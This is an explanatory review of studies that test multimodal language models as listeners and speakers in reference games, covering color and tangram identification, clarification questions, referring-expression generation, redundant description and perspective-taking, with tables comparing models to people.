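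In *Colors in Context*, Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues (2017) recorded 948 online games of this kind, with 53,365 messages. In a third of the rounds all three colors were far apart ("far"), in a third one of the other patches was close to the target ("split"), and in a third all three were close together ("close"). Human matchers were right in 97% of far rounds, 90% of split rounds and 83% of close rounds. Directors chose different basic color words for the same target when its neighbors changed. They typed 1.7 words on average in far rounds and 3.3 in close ones, and superlatives such as "the bluest one" rose from 2% of messages to 17%.

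### Color patches and color grids

*Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners in Simple Reference Resolution* (Junker, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tests nine versions of three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on these rounds. Each model received the three patches side by side in one image and the players' whole chat, and had to answer left, middle or right. The paper also uses 197 games from a 2019 study in which each object was a three-by-three grid of colored squares, so a director might type "Bottom left is bright pink". The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the nine versions and their sizes in billions of parameters.

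| Model | Patches, all | Patches, far | Patches, close | Grids, all | Grids, far | Grids, close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro 1B | 36.1 | 38.1 | 34.8 | 33.3 | 33.2 | 33.3 |
| Janus-Pro 7B | 68.4 | 83.9 | 56.8 | 39.5 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 80.3 | 93.1 | 70.2 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 36.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 72B | 62.3 | 75.8 | 51.2 | 39.9 | 42.0 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 83.0 | 94.1 | 73.8 | 45.2 | 47.7 | 43.4 |
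| Qwen2-VL 72B | 87.5 | 95.1 | 80.3 | 66.5 | 70.2 | 63.2 |
| People | 90.0 | 97.0 | 83.3 | 92.7 | 96.0 | 89.8 |

On patches, the largest Qwen model came within 2.5 points of people, and its accuracy fell about as much as theirs in the close rounds. Size alone doesn't explain the differences between models. The 34-billion-parameter LLaVA beat the 72-billion one by 18 points, probably because the LLaVA versions that Junker and colleagues tested are built on different language models.

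The grids were much harder for every model, though not for people. Assuming that a listener either knows the answer or guesses at random, Qwen2-VL 72B knew the answer in about half of the grid rounds and people knew it in about 89%. The model scored 26 points below people in far rounds and 27 points below them in close ones, so trouble with similar shades can't be the main cause of the gap. Long messages weren't the cause either, because when the researchers kept only dialogues of at most five words, made up largely of basic color terms, the model's score on grids fell slightly to 65.9%, while people's rose to 94.5%.

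### Errors of seeing and errors of context

A model may choose wrongly because it saw the colors inaccurately, because it names them differently than the director does, or because it failed to take the other candidates into account despite seeing and naming the colors well.

In one of Junker and colleagues' examples, the director typed "orange". The word also fitted a redder patch, but a person would have called that patch "red" in that context. All four LLaVA versions picked the redder patch. They seem not to have considered what else the director could have typed, which is the step that the pragmatic listener formula adds. But they could also have made a perceptual error, if they represented the redder patch as a typical orange. In another example, the description was a comparative, and every model the researchers list for it chose the same wrong patch. Junker and colleagues say that their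 results don't separate the kinds of reasoning involved.

The close rounds don't separate them either, because those rounds are harder in two ways. The shades are more alike, and the directors more often used comparatives, superlatives and negations, which a listener can't interpret without comparing the patches. Janus-Pro 7B trailed people by 13 points in far rounds and 27 in close ones, and either difficulty could explain the wider gap.

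*Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara et al., 2025) tested seeing and naming without context by showing six open-weight models a single color at a time. On 111 typical colors, four of the six matched human color names at least 94% of the time. On the full set of 330, which includes many in-between shades, agreement with two computational models of human color naming was only 64% to 83%. Janus-Pro 7B, which is also in the table above, dropped from 98% to 81%, so at least part of its trouble with similar patches may come from seeing or naming colors, before it reasons about the director. GLM4.1V called many different shades "blue", which would give a listener little help in telling two blue patches apart.

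Some models made an error of context with the grids, unrelated to color vision: they took a word for a square's position inside a grid as the position of the whole grid. In one round the director typed "the right bottom is a bright purplish blue", meaning the bottom right square of the left-hand grid, and all the models listed for that example answered "right". Junker and colleagues then took the dialogues that contained exactly one of the words "left", "middle" and "right". A model that didn't confuse squares with grids should have given that word as its answer about a third of the time. LLaVA-NeXT 34B answered "middle" in 99.5% of the dialogues containing "middle", and Qwen2-VL 72B did so in 69%. In the original games the two players saw the objects in different orders, so a grid's position would not have helped identify it, but the prompt did not tell the models that.

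In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) repeated the grid task with "first", "second" and "third" as the possible answers, which removes the overlap. They supplied only the director's opening description. The newer Qwen2.5-VL 72B still scored only 71% on the full data, so the overlap can't fully explain the models' errors. But OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which they tested on about 480 rounds, scored 91%, against 94% for people. This suggests that grids were difficult in 2025 largely because of which models the researchers could run. Junker and colleagues had warned that commercial models might behave differently.

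### Tangrams and the players' history

Most directors and matchers share a vocabulary for colors but not for tangrams, so a description of a tangram often depends on what the players have said before. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models* (Tan, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025) tested how much models gain from that history. It used ten recorded games in which a director and one or more matchers went through the same 12 tangrams six times, typing in a chat box. The games came from *Idiosyncratic but not opaque* (Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025), a study by some of the same researchers, who had picked them because the players ended up with short, unusual names for the tangrams.

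Tan and colleagues tested four open-weight models: Qwen2.5-VL 32B, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.2 11B and Kimi-VL. Each received one picture of all 12 figures, lettered A to L, then some earlier descriptions with the correct letters, then a new description. The score was the probability the model assigned to the correct letter. The researchers varied the earlier descriptions in eight ways.

| Earlier descriptions supplied | How the models did |
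|---|---|
| None | Slightly above the 8.3% chance level |
| Same game, original order | Rose quickly to about 80% |
| Same game, shuffled | Generally below the original order |
| Same game, reversed | Better than shuffled |
| Same game, without any earlier description of the figure being tested | Low |
| One different game | 30% to 50% |
| A mixture of different games, rounds in order | 30% to 50% |
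| A mixture of games in random order | Improved as the number of examples grew |

Qwen2.5-VL was an exception to the good results with relevant history. Its accuracy was much worse in later rounds, and the researchers suspect this was because the input had grown long.

For comparison, 89 to 107 people read the transcripts in each of four of these conditions. They had not played in the games, but they did well from the start, even when the earlier descriptions came from unrelated games. In a separate experiment, Boyce and colleagues found that outsiders who read single descriptions in no particular order chose the right figure 62% of the time. People evidently already have a good idea of what another person might see in a tangram.

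The models could have reached 80% accuracy just by matching words in the shared history. Each figure kept the same letter throughout, so a model could find an earlier description that shared words with the new one and repeat its letter. If "ice skater" was C in the second round, it was still C in the fifth. Tan and colleagues tested this by removing the picture. All the models were then at or near chance in the first round, so they had been using the picture when they had no earlier descriptions to copy from. Most did worse overall, but Llama 3.2 did better in most conditions without the picture. Accuracy also stayed low when the researchers removed the earlier descriptions of the tested figure, as expected if the models were matching words. People rely on remembered names too, but a listener who only matches words could not tell a good name for a figure from a bad one.

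The comparison with people was also unequal. The models received the correct answer to every earlier turn, while people learned only whether their own choice was right. After a wrong choice, a person could rule out one letter but still had eleven left. When a figure came up again after a correct choice, both people and models were right more than 70% of the time, apart from Qwen2.5-VL in one condition. After a wrong choice, people were right only about half the time, while the models other than Qwen2.5-VL generally recovered when the history came from the same game, in original or shuffled order. Some of the models' rapid improvement therefore came from having better information than people did.

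Tan and colleagues also examined whether models and people found the same descriptions hard. With the history in its original order, the correlation between a model's accuracy and people's across descriptions ranged from 0.10 to 0.27. These correlations are weak, but two random halves of the human participants correlated at only 0.42, so no model could have been expected to do much better than that. With the history reversed, the models reached 0.23 to 0.40, compared with 0.48 between people. The correlations were highest, at 0.55 to 0.61, when the earlier descriptions came from random games. People and models may find the same tangrams hard but use relevant history differently. However, the researchers averaged over repeated presentations in the random condition, which removes noise and would raise the correlation anyway.

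Several results suggest that many of the errors on tangrams come from how models see the figures. In the random condition, Tan and colleagues looked for words that went with an unusually large gap between people and models. The list included body parts such as "leg" and "arm", as well as "behind" and "up", but not "person", "triangle" or "square". They conclude that models have most trouble with parts that a figure has only if one sees it as a person. The evidence is a little inconsistent, since "right" was on the list and "left" was not.

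Bingham (2026), in *TRACE*, tested six models that don't generate text but score how well a caption fits a picture. Given a director's first message and 12 tangrams, the models chose correctly 15% to 39% of the time, while people did so 77% to 80% of the time. Bingham also built a system with no learned vision, which searched the web for images using words from the message and compared their shapes with the tangrams by older geometric methods. It did as well as the best of the six models. Because this system doesn't reason about the director, matching words to outlines better would probably close some of the gap with people even without such reasoning. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests shape recognition more directly, by having models recognize whole shapes from local cues. GPT-5.5 recognized 18% of 60 items, and the two people who took the same set averaged 67%. Two people are a small sample,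 but all seven participants averaged 66% over a larger set.

The newest models in these tests differ widely on tangrams. *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (Wang and Rambow, 2026) tested eight models on human descriptions of dogs, baskets and tangrams. When the models had to choose without asking questions, GPT-5.5 trailed people by 58 points on the tangrams. Gemini 3.1 Pro trailed by 6, a gap that was not statistically significant. More reasoning before answering made little difference to GPT-5.4, which scored 51% with no reasoning, 52% with medium and 49% with high, as one would expect if its problem was in seeing the figures. Nobody appears to have published a listener test of GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

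### What a forced choice leaves out

In all of these tests the model is an overhearer, reading descriptions written for somebody else who could reply. Boyce and colleagues found that people choose less accurately as overhearers than as players. Reading a game's descriptions in order, instead of shuffled, roughly doubled an outsider's odds of choosing correctly. Having played in the game raised the odds about fourfold beyond that. The researchers acknowledge that the players may simply have tried harder. But a matcher also helps to make the description, as in Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's tangram games, so the model reads words that suited another listener.

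Tests that ask a model to choose among labeled options also don't measure its uncertainty. A lucky guess counts as much as a confident answer, and a model that has misunderstood the description has no way to find out. The model is also given the set of possible objects, which always includes the target, whereas someone standing in a kitchen has to work out whether "the chipped one" refers to the mugs on the counter or those in the sink. A high score therefore shows that a model can often connect a finished description with the right object, but not that it would notice an inadequate description or do anything useful about it. People often do both. Ali and colleagues cite a study across many languages in which someone stopped to fix a problem of understanding every 84 seconds on average.

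### Asking when unsure

Ali and colleagues gave models this option in the color grid game. They first measured each model's confidence by running every round five times and counting how often it gave its most common answer. They then changed the instructions to make the model ask a question if it couldn't tell which grid the director meant.

GPT-5-mini asked a question in 13% of rounds, and more often when the colors were similar (17%) than when they were far apart (6%). In the earlier run, it had been right on only 71% of the rounds it later asked about, compared with 91% overall. Its questions were therefore reasonably well targeted, but it asked in only about four in ten of the rounds it had got wrong. Qwen2.5-VL 72B asked in 24% of rounds, about equally often in easy and hard ones. Its average confidence was 87% on the rounds where it asked and 91% overall. The 7-billion-parameter version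 almost never asked.

The models' questions were often poor. When a director typed "Middle square is dark purple", the larger Qwen model asked the speaker to clarify which grid was meant, without saying what was unclear. One of the researchers judged that only 42% of its 116 questions were relevant to the task. She answered all 116, rewording the original description when a question was too vague to answer. With her replies, the model's accuracy on those rounds fell from 78% to 74%, while its confidence rose from 87% to 90%. GPT-5-mini sometimes asked more specific questions. In one example, it pointed out that no bottom-right square looked plainly grey and asked about the shade, but it also asked outright whether the director meant the left, middle or right grid.

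These models had explicit instructions to ask for clarification. In *AmbiSteer*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) found that without such instructions, three open-weight models with about 8 billion parameters each almost never ask, even when the question is "What is the man holding?" and the picture shows several men. An instruction to ask raised the rate for Qwen3-VL to 44%. The rate reached 92% when the researchers also added a fixed vector to the network's internal activity, chosen to push it toward asking. However, the models then asked needlessly about clear questions too, which breaks Grice's maxim of quantity.

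To help models decide when to ask for clarification, the researchers trained a simple classifier on Qwen3-VL's internal activity to predict whether a question was ambiguous. It was right 77% of the time on one data set and 94% on another. When they used its predictions to push models toward or away from asking, the share of questions that the three models handled appropriately rose from 59% to 77%. So the network apparently had usable information about ambiguity that did not affect its default answers. The classifier could have learned incidental features of how each data set words its ambiguous questions, but that is less likely to explain why the models' behavior improved.

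Wang and Rambow varied how much a matcher had to find out for itself. GPT-5.4 played the director, using a description a person had written in a successful game. The matcher received the full description and could not ask questions, the full description with optional questions, or one vague detail with optional questions. In the hardest version, it received no description and had to identify the object by asking questions that the director answered with yes, no or unclear. The table gives the percentage correct for four of the eight models across all objects.

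| Model | Full description, no questions | Full description, questions allowed | One detail, questions allowed | Questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.5 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8 | 69.5 | 71.4 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 48.8 | 50.5 | 44.0 | 23.9 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 47.9 | 49.0 | 37.1 | 13.5 |

The two strongest models did as well with one vague detail as with a full description, so they could recover the missing information from that starting point. Weaker models did worse with the vague detail, and GPT-5.4-Mini, which asked the fewest questions, had the largest drop. With no description, every model did worse than it had with a full one. In principle, five yes-or-no questions that each halve the remaining candidates are enough to find one object among 18, the largest set in the study. But it is hard to think of a question that splits a set of similar baskets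 in half, and the models also had to combine the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more questions than GPT-5.5 when there was no description, but it was right less often.

The human baseline is not a fair comparison for the question-only version, because the people in the original games could talk freely and no one was tested under the question-only rules. For two of the four sets of objects, the researchers also kept only games with high scores, which raises the baseline above typical human performance. However, the test favored the models in one respect, because the director was a language model. When GPT-5.4 also wrote the descriptions, the models generally did better than with descriptions written by people.

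More reasoning did help once questions were allowed. GPT-5.4's accuracy on tangrams rose from 52% to 61%, though nearly all of the gain came with a medium amount of reasoning. The models usually reported more confidence than their accuracy justified, especially when they had started with little information. They could also change earlier choices, but did so in under 2% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro revised 17 choices and corrected 13 of them. GPT-5.4 revised six and corrected none, but its stated confidence rose by 11 points on average.

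## Single-turn tests of models as speakers

In the reverse task, called referring expression generation, the model takes the director's job. Researchers mark one object in a picture, and the model has to describe it so that someone who sees the picture without the mark can find it. Under Grice's maxim of quantity, a good description gives enough detail to rule out every other object and no more.

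Computer programs were generating descriptions to single out objects long before language models did. In 1995 Robert Dale and Ehud Reiter published an influential algorithm that uses a list of each object's properties and an order of preference among them, such as color before condition. The program considers the target's properties in that order and keeps each one that rules out at least one remaining object, until only the target is left. Suppose two of four mugs are blue, and one of the blue mugs has the only chip. "Blue" rules out two mugs and "chipped" rules out a third, so the output is "the blue chipped mug", although "the chipped mug" would be enough. Dale and Reiter did not count this as a fault, because people also include unnecessary properties.

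A multimodal model gets a picture instead of a list. It has to recognize the objects before it can choose among their properties.

### The RefOI test

Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation*, tested eight models on their RefOI set of 1,485 photographs. They avoided the usual test pictures because models may have trained on them. In about two thirds of the photographs, the marked object appears with others of its kind. Trained annotators wrote three descriptions of each object and spoke two more.

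The researchers showed the models a photograph with a red box around one object. In the ordinary prompts, they asked for a description that would let another person find the object, and in the brief prompts they also asked for as few words as possible. Human listeners then saw the photograph without the box and could click on an object, report that nothing fitted, or report that several things did. A click counted as correct if it landed inside the outline of the boxed object. When a description worked, the listeners also marked the words that had helped them, and the researchers counted the rest as surplus.

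| Speaker | Found, ordinary prompt | Found, brief prompt | Surplus words, ordinary prompt | Surplus words, brief prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60% | 52% | 90% | 53% |
| InternLM-XComposer2 7B | 52% | 52% | 93% | 80% |
| LLaVA 34B | 47% | 37% | 93% | 56% |
| MiniCPM-V 2.5 | 45% | 46% | 93% | 73% |
| CogVLM-Grounding | 27% | 34% | 26% | 30% |
| GLaMM | 4% | 5% | 75% | 71% |
| People, speaking | 92% | | 9% | |
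| People, writing | 89% | | 7% | |

The strongest model in the test, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. Nobody appears to have published RefOI results for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

### Ambiguity, surplus detail and odd choices

Most of the failures came from descriptions that fitted several objects. Listeners using GPT-4o's ordinary descriptions found the marked object 83% of the time when it was the only one of its kind in the picture, and 48% of the time when there were others. With people's spoken descriptions, they found it 94% and 92% of the time. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, a person wrote "Eggs benedict on the left", while a model's description, "A small sandwich on slider", fitted more than one thing on the table. Some errors came from misidentifying the object, as when one model described a black dog in mid-leap as a "black gardening glove".

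Even descriptions that identified the object often included unnecessary detail. A long description of the same eggs benedict gave its position on the plate, which was enough to find it, and then added that it was a traditional food in Western countries and suitable for breakfast. Many model descriptions also began by mentioning the object in the red box, although the listener could not see the box. This was partly because the prompts never told the models that the listener's picture had no box. Several of the ordinary prompts also encouraged detail, such as by asking for the features that made the object stand out.

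Ma and colleagues also argue that the models choose different properties than people do, even when several would work. They tested this with 625 simple generated images, each showing a target and one other shape. The target was always a light grey square on the left. The other shape's size, shade, roundness and position each varied in five steps. People picked the most natural of four phrases: the smaller one, the lighter one, the left one or the square one. The researchers compared these choices with the probabilities that three versions of LLaVA gave to the same phrases. People chose the word for a feature more often as the two shapes differed more in that feature, but the models' probabilities changed much less. People also slightly preferred "left" to "smaller", while the models tended to leave location out. This experiment covered only LLaVA, but word counts from the photographs show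 the same preference for appearance over location in all eight models.

### Why automatic scores hide the problem

Human listeners are expensive, so developers usually score descriptions automatically. Some of the standard measures count the words that a description shares with one a person wrote. One of these, BLEU, also penalizes short outputs. It lowers the score of a model that writes "cookie" where the person wrote "largest cookie", even when there is only one cookie in the picture. CogVLM-Grounding had the best or nearly the best scores on most automatic measures with the brief prompts, but listeners found the object from its descriptions only 34% of the time.

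Other measures use a trained network to rate how well text and image match. On one of them, CLIPScore, GPT-4o's ordinary descriptions scored 81 and people's written ones scored 70. A long caption that mentions everything about an object matches the picture well, whether or not it distinguishes the object from its neighbors.

A more promising method is to use a second model as the listener, but the model that Ma and colleagues tried was a poor substitute for human listeners. It found the object from only 65% of people's spoken descriptions, so GPT-4o appeared to trail people by 23 points, compared with 32 when the listeners were human. The model agreed with human listeners on 62% of GPT-4o's ordinary descriptions, but their success rates alone would produce about 48% agreement by chance. Its result on a single description was therefore weak evidence of whether a person would find the object.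 In one case, GPT-4o described a chocolate cookie by its crackled surface and the checkered cloth under it. The listener model found the right cookie, probably because it was the most prominent one, but a human listener reported several matches.

### When redundant words help the listener

People add unnecessary words too. When asked to point out the only small pin in a display, they often call it "the small blue pin". They seldom add size in the same way, by saying "the small blue pin" when "the blue pin" is enough. Many researchers took such habits as evidence that speakers are not economical with words after all.

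Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2019), in *When redundancy is useful*, explain the difference by changing one part of the rational speech act model so that a word can fit an object to varying degrees. In the original formula, an utterance is either true or false of an object, so "blue" adds nothing once "small" has ruled out every other pin.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. The target is a small blue pin, shown with a big blue pin and a big red pin. "Small" fits small pins to degree 0.8 and big ones to degree 0.2, while "blue" is more reliable, fitting blue pins to degree 0.99 and red ones to degree 0.01. A literal listener who hears "small" gives the target a probability of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2), or 0.67. If the speaker says "small blue", the degrees multiply and the probability rises to 0.80. If the other two pins are instead a small red one and a big red one, color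 alone is enough. "Blue" gives the target 0.98, and "small blue" raises this only to 0.99. The extra color word therefore helps the listener enough to be worth saying, but the extra size word does not.

Redundant words can also save the listener time. Rubio-Fernández (2016), in *How Redundant Are Redundant Color Adjectives?*, points out that the word "blue" in "the blue cup" helps someone find the only cup on a table if the other objects have other colors, but not if everything is blue. Speakers in her experiments used more redundant color words when the objects differed in color. English speakers also used more of them than Spanish speakers. In Spanish, the adjective comes after the noun, so the listener may have found the cup before hearing its color.

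*Search Efficiency Drives Reference Production Across Modalities, But Colour Is Special* (Giles, Rubio-Fernandez and Mollica, 2026) tested the idea with sound as well as sight. Its 72 participants watched three baseball bats fall, heard each one land, and described one of them by its color, its material or both. They could tell the material only from the sound. The odds that a participant mentioned a property that wasn't needed to identify the bat were about three times as high when that property was easy to perceive and the needed one was hard as when the reverse was true. The odds of adding an unneeded color were also about four times those of adding an unneeded material, although the researchers had matched the two properties for difficulty. A second experiment with less distinctive colors did not explain this difference.

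Listeners sometimes find an object faster when given more description than they need to identify it. In *When more is more* (Rehrig, Cullimore and colleagues, 2021), 48 people searched photographs for an object that was the only one of its kind. After an instruction such as "Find the lamp", they took 1.91 seconds on average. Adding the object's color reduced this to 1.79 seconds, which was not a reliable difference, but it did reliably shorten the time before their eyes reached the object. Adding the quarter of the picture the object was in, as in "on the upper left", reduced the total to 1.27 seconds. In a second experiment, the instructions gave the location relative to furniture, such as "on the shelf", and neither color nor location reliably shortened the time before people's eyes reached the object.

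So a few redundant words about location, which the models in RefOI tended to omit, can help a listener a good deal. But these experiments give little support to a hundred-word description. Rehrig's participants read the instruction before the picture appeared, so reading time did not count against the longer versions. And Ma and colleagues' measure of surplus already allows for useful redundancy, because listeners marked any word that had helped them, even if it was not strictly necessary.

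Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, measured how long listeners took to find the object described. Listeners looked at a picture while a synthetic voice read the description, and clicked on the object when they found it. The 800 pictures included 400 from RefOI. Descriptions by people averaged 3.4 words, and listeners found 92.5% of the objects, taking 3.9 seconds on average. Descriptions by Molmo 7B, an open-weight model from 2024, averaged 15.4 words, and listeners found 75.2% of the objects, taking 8.2 seconds on average. This suggests that the additional words were not guiding the search.

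A little redundancy could still be a sign that a model resembles people. *Color Overmodification Emerges from Data-Driven Learning and Pragmatic Reasoning* (2022) trained small neural speakers from scratch on 75,000 reference games with colored shapes. These speakers also added color words they did not need, and a version that explicitly reasoned about a listener added them much more often.

### Choosing nouns and quantifiers

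A speaker also has to choose a noun. People usually say "the dog" even where "the animal" would identify it, but they tend to call a penguin a penguin rather than a bird. They also disagree about what to call an object, especially an unusual one, so a model that resembles people should vary its names in similar proportions.

Testoni, Sprott and Pezzelle (2024), in *Naming, Describing, and Quantifying Visual Objects in Humans and LLMs*, compared the word choices of three early multimodal models, FROMAGe, BLIP-2 and LLaVA, with those of people. Some of the models came close to matching how often people used particular nouns and attributes such as color. All three failed on quantifiers, words such as "few" and "most" that express how many of the objects in a scene have some property. To choose a quantifier, a speaker has to estimate a proportion and know which word people would use for it.

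Naming seems to be less of an obstacle for later models. GPT-4o succeeded with objects that were the only one of their kind, which suggests that it usually found a usable noun. It did somewhat worse on kinds of object missing from COCO, a widely used set of training pictures, with 56% found against 63% for kinds in COCO. In 2026, GPT-5.5 could even invent workable labels, such as "bunny red eye", for baskets that have no agreed names. Nobody appears to have repeated the quantifier part of the test on later models, so it is unknown whether they choose quantifiers as people do.

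### Ability or trained habit

A model might write too much because it can't tell which details the listener needs, or because it was trained to describe things fully regardless. The evidence suggests that the excess length is mostly a habit from training, and that the ambiguity in models' descriptions was partly due to a lack of ability, at least in 2024.

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) compared 76 text assistants on questions that call for short answers, and found large differences even among highly capable ones. Wordiness therefore also occurs without pictures, and it can persist in more capable models. Wright and Suhr reduced it through training. They cut Molmo's descriptions from about 15 words to 4.0 by rewarding the model according to where a simulated listener looked, and human listeners found as many objects as before.

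Instructions can do the same for newer models. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model play director and matcher with pictures of baskets. Asked to be informative but concise, GPT-5.5 used about 710 words a round to identify 12 baskets. When the prompt told the director to keep descriptions as short as possible, the word count fell by 76%, and the director used about five words per basket from the first round. Accuracy stayed at 97.5%.

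GPT-5.5 could evidently write short descriptions that worked, but it did not do so when given only the general principle. The two prompts differed in output format and other instructions, so the order to be brief may not account for all of the improvement. Because the matcher was another copy of the director, it may have understood "bunny red eye" more easily than a person would.

The cause of this wordiness is less clear. Ma and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning from AI feedback caused MiniCPM-V's long descriptions. But LLaVA 13B and XComposer, which they list as having only supervised fine-tuning, had almost the same share of surplus words as MiniCPM-V, 92% and 93%. Long example answers in the fine-tuning data could explain all three. A reward that ignores length also leads to longer messages. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025),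 speakers rewarded only for being understood were more accurate than speakers who were also penalized for length, but wrote much longer messages.

Habit explains the ambiguity less well. When GPT-4o had to be brief in the RefOI test, listeners' success fell only from 83% to 81% for objects that were the only ones of their kind, but from 48% to 37% for objects with others like them. The model had shortened its descriptions partly by dropping words that distinguished the object from similar ones. CogVLM-Grounding is a clearer case, since its descriptions were short by default and usually failed.

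The brief prompt understated GPT-4o's ability. Adding "Think step by step" to it raised the share of objects that listeners found from 52% to 66%, and a summary of Grice's maxims raised it to 64%. The share of surplus words also rose, from 53% to 66% with the first change and 62% with the second. Even when listeners found 66% of the objects, GPT-4o was more than 20 points behind people.

A more direct test would hold the prompt constant and change the scene. A model that adapts its descriptions to what the listener needs would write more only when the objects were similar, as Monroe's directors did with similar colors. A model that always describes objects fully would write about the same amount either way. Researchers could also show a model its own ambiguous description, with the box removed, and ask how many objects fit. If it counted the second cookie, it had the needed information but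 failed to use it while writing. If it didn't, the fault would lie in seeing or comparing the objects, and instructions to be brief or clear probably wouldn't fix it.

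## Tests of perspective, pointing and tone of voice

In most reference games, a good description works whoever gives it. "The chipped mug" picks out the same mug for everyone in the kitchen, but perspectival words such as "mine" and "that one" can pick out different mugs depending on who says them. The same sentence can also convey different things in different tones of voice.

### "Mine" and "this one"

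Dong, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans*, compared 360 people with seven multimodal models on three tasks. Every picture showed a boy and a girl on opposite sides of a table with four objects on it. One child was speaking, and one was looking at an object to show a preference for it. Participants took the speaker's role and chose one of four sentences to say, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

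In the vocabulary task, the four objects were different and the options named them, as in "I prefer the boat". In the possessive task, two identical pairs of objects lay at opposite ends of the table, and each pair belonged to the child beside it. The options were "I prefer mine", "I prefer yours", "You prefer mine" and "You prefer yours". For example, if the boy was speaking and the girl was looking at one of his objects, the right answer was "You prefer mine". In the demonstrative task, all four objects were identical and the options ended in "this one" or "that one". "This one" was right if the target was the object nearest the speaker, and "that one" if it was the farthest.

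A different group of 120 people did each task. They were right 99.8% of the time with object names, 93% with possessives and 83% with demonstratives. Another 100 people did all three tasks and had nearly the same scores. Most of the models came close to people on object names. The best model on possessives, Llama-4-Scout, scored 85.7%, and the best on demonstratives, GPT-4o, scored 70.2%. The four smallest models, with 4 or 8 billion parameters, did little better than chance on demonstratives.

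People may have scored lower on demonstratives partly because these words are vague. When another 100 people rated how likely a speaker was to mean each object, the ratings for "mine" and "yours" divided the table cleanly in two. Ratings for "this one" fell gradually with distance from the speaker, and "that one" was vaguer still. However, the target in the main task was always the nearest or the farthest object, so vagueness shouldn't have mattered much.

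People and models did different versions of the tasks. People saw pictures with a speech bubble over the speaker and a line to the object from the eyes of either the speaker or the other child. The models' pictures had a green square around the object instead, and came with a written prompt stating who was speaking, who was looking, and either whose the object was or which child it was close to. Dong and colleagues made these changes because the models misread the pictures designed for people. GPT-4o recognized the object in only 38% of those pictures, compared with 100% of the adapted ones.

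The adapted version removed most of the need to interpret images. When a model played the boy and was told that the object was close to him, it only had to choose "this one" over "that one" and decide whether to begin with "I" or "You". GPT-4o still chose the wrong sentence 30% of the time. Dong and colleagues attribute the errors on demonstratives to weak spatial reasoning. But when they asked the models directly whether the object was close to the speaker, every model was right at least 91% of the time, which makes that explanation doubtful. The models could apparently tell whether the object was close but didn't reliably choose the matching word.

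The researchers then removed cues one at a time. When the prompt no longer said which child the model was playing, the scores of GPT-4o, Llama-4-Scout and Gemma-3 dropped. The smaller models' scores hardly changed, so they probably hadn't been using that information. Every model scored substantially lower on possessives when the prompt didn't say who owned the object. When it didn't say which child the object was close to, only GPT-4o's score on demonstratives clearly fell, so the other models seem to have made little use of that cue.

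Putting green squares around all four objects hid which one was the target in the picture, but this made almost no difference to scores, unsurprisingly, since the prompt still contained the answer. Removing the information from both the picture and the prompt lowered scores more than removing it from the prompt alone, so the models were getting some information from the pictures. GPT-4o scored 70% on possessives with no picture, but only 27% with an unrelated one.

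Dong and colleagues also told the three strongest models to reason step by step about who was speaking, who had the preference and who owned the object, which brought their scores on possessives close to people's. Similar instructions for demonstratives helped GPT-4o and Llama-4-Scout only slightly, and mostly with the choice between "I" and "you". Those instructions told the models to consider who was close to the object, but didn't explain that "this one" refers to nearby things. Showing the models four solved examples instead was less effective. It clearly improved only GPT-4o's scores on possessives, and it lowered the other two models' scores on that task.

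The models tested were already old when Dong and colleagues presented the study at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Nobody appears to have repeated it with GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The researchers also warn against reading the results as evidence of a general failure to understand other minds, because the test used one simple scene, fixed answers and only English.

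### Seeing the scene from the other side

If two people face each other across a table, "the jar on the left" is a different jar for each of them. Psychologists distinguish two abilities. The first is working out whether another person can see something, which only requires following their line of sight. The second is working out how it looks to that person, which requires setting aside one's own view. Children acquire the second ability later.

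*Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (Prunty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities in four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and o4-mini. The models saw a room from above, with a person in it and symbols on the floor, such as a 6 that reads as a 9 from the opposite side. The hardest question was which symbol the person could see on their left or right. When the person faced within 45 degrees of the viewer's direction, GPT-4o was right 75% of the time and o3 77%. When the person faced nearly the opposite way, GPT-4o scored 2% and o3 31%. Random guessing would probably score above 2%, which suggests that GPT-4o kept answering from its own viewpoint.

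On easier questions, o3 and o4-mini did best when the person's view matched the viewer's or was its opposite, and worse at the angles in between. They may have used a shortcut, such as swapping left and right whenever the person faced the viewer, instead of working out the person's view.

Prunty and colleagues also adapted a reference game in which a director stands on the far side of a grid of objects and can't see some of them. The models had trouble with words such as "leftmost" when the director added "from my point of view". Accuracy was higher overall when the grid was drawn in text characters, but the pattern was the same, so poor vision can't be the whole explanation.

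In these tests, the model only has to interpret someone else's view. *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication* (Tang, Mao and Suhr, 2024) also made models describe one of three balls in a realistic 3D room to a listener standing elsewhere in the room. The target looked blue to the speaker, but all three balls looked red to the listener, so the speaker had to describe the target's position. When people wrote the descriptions, human listeners picked the right ball 87.6% of the time. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

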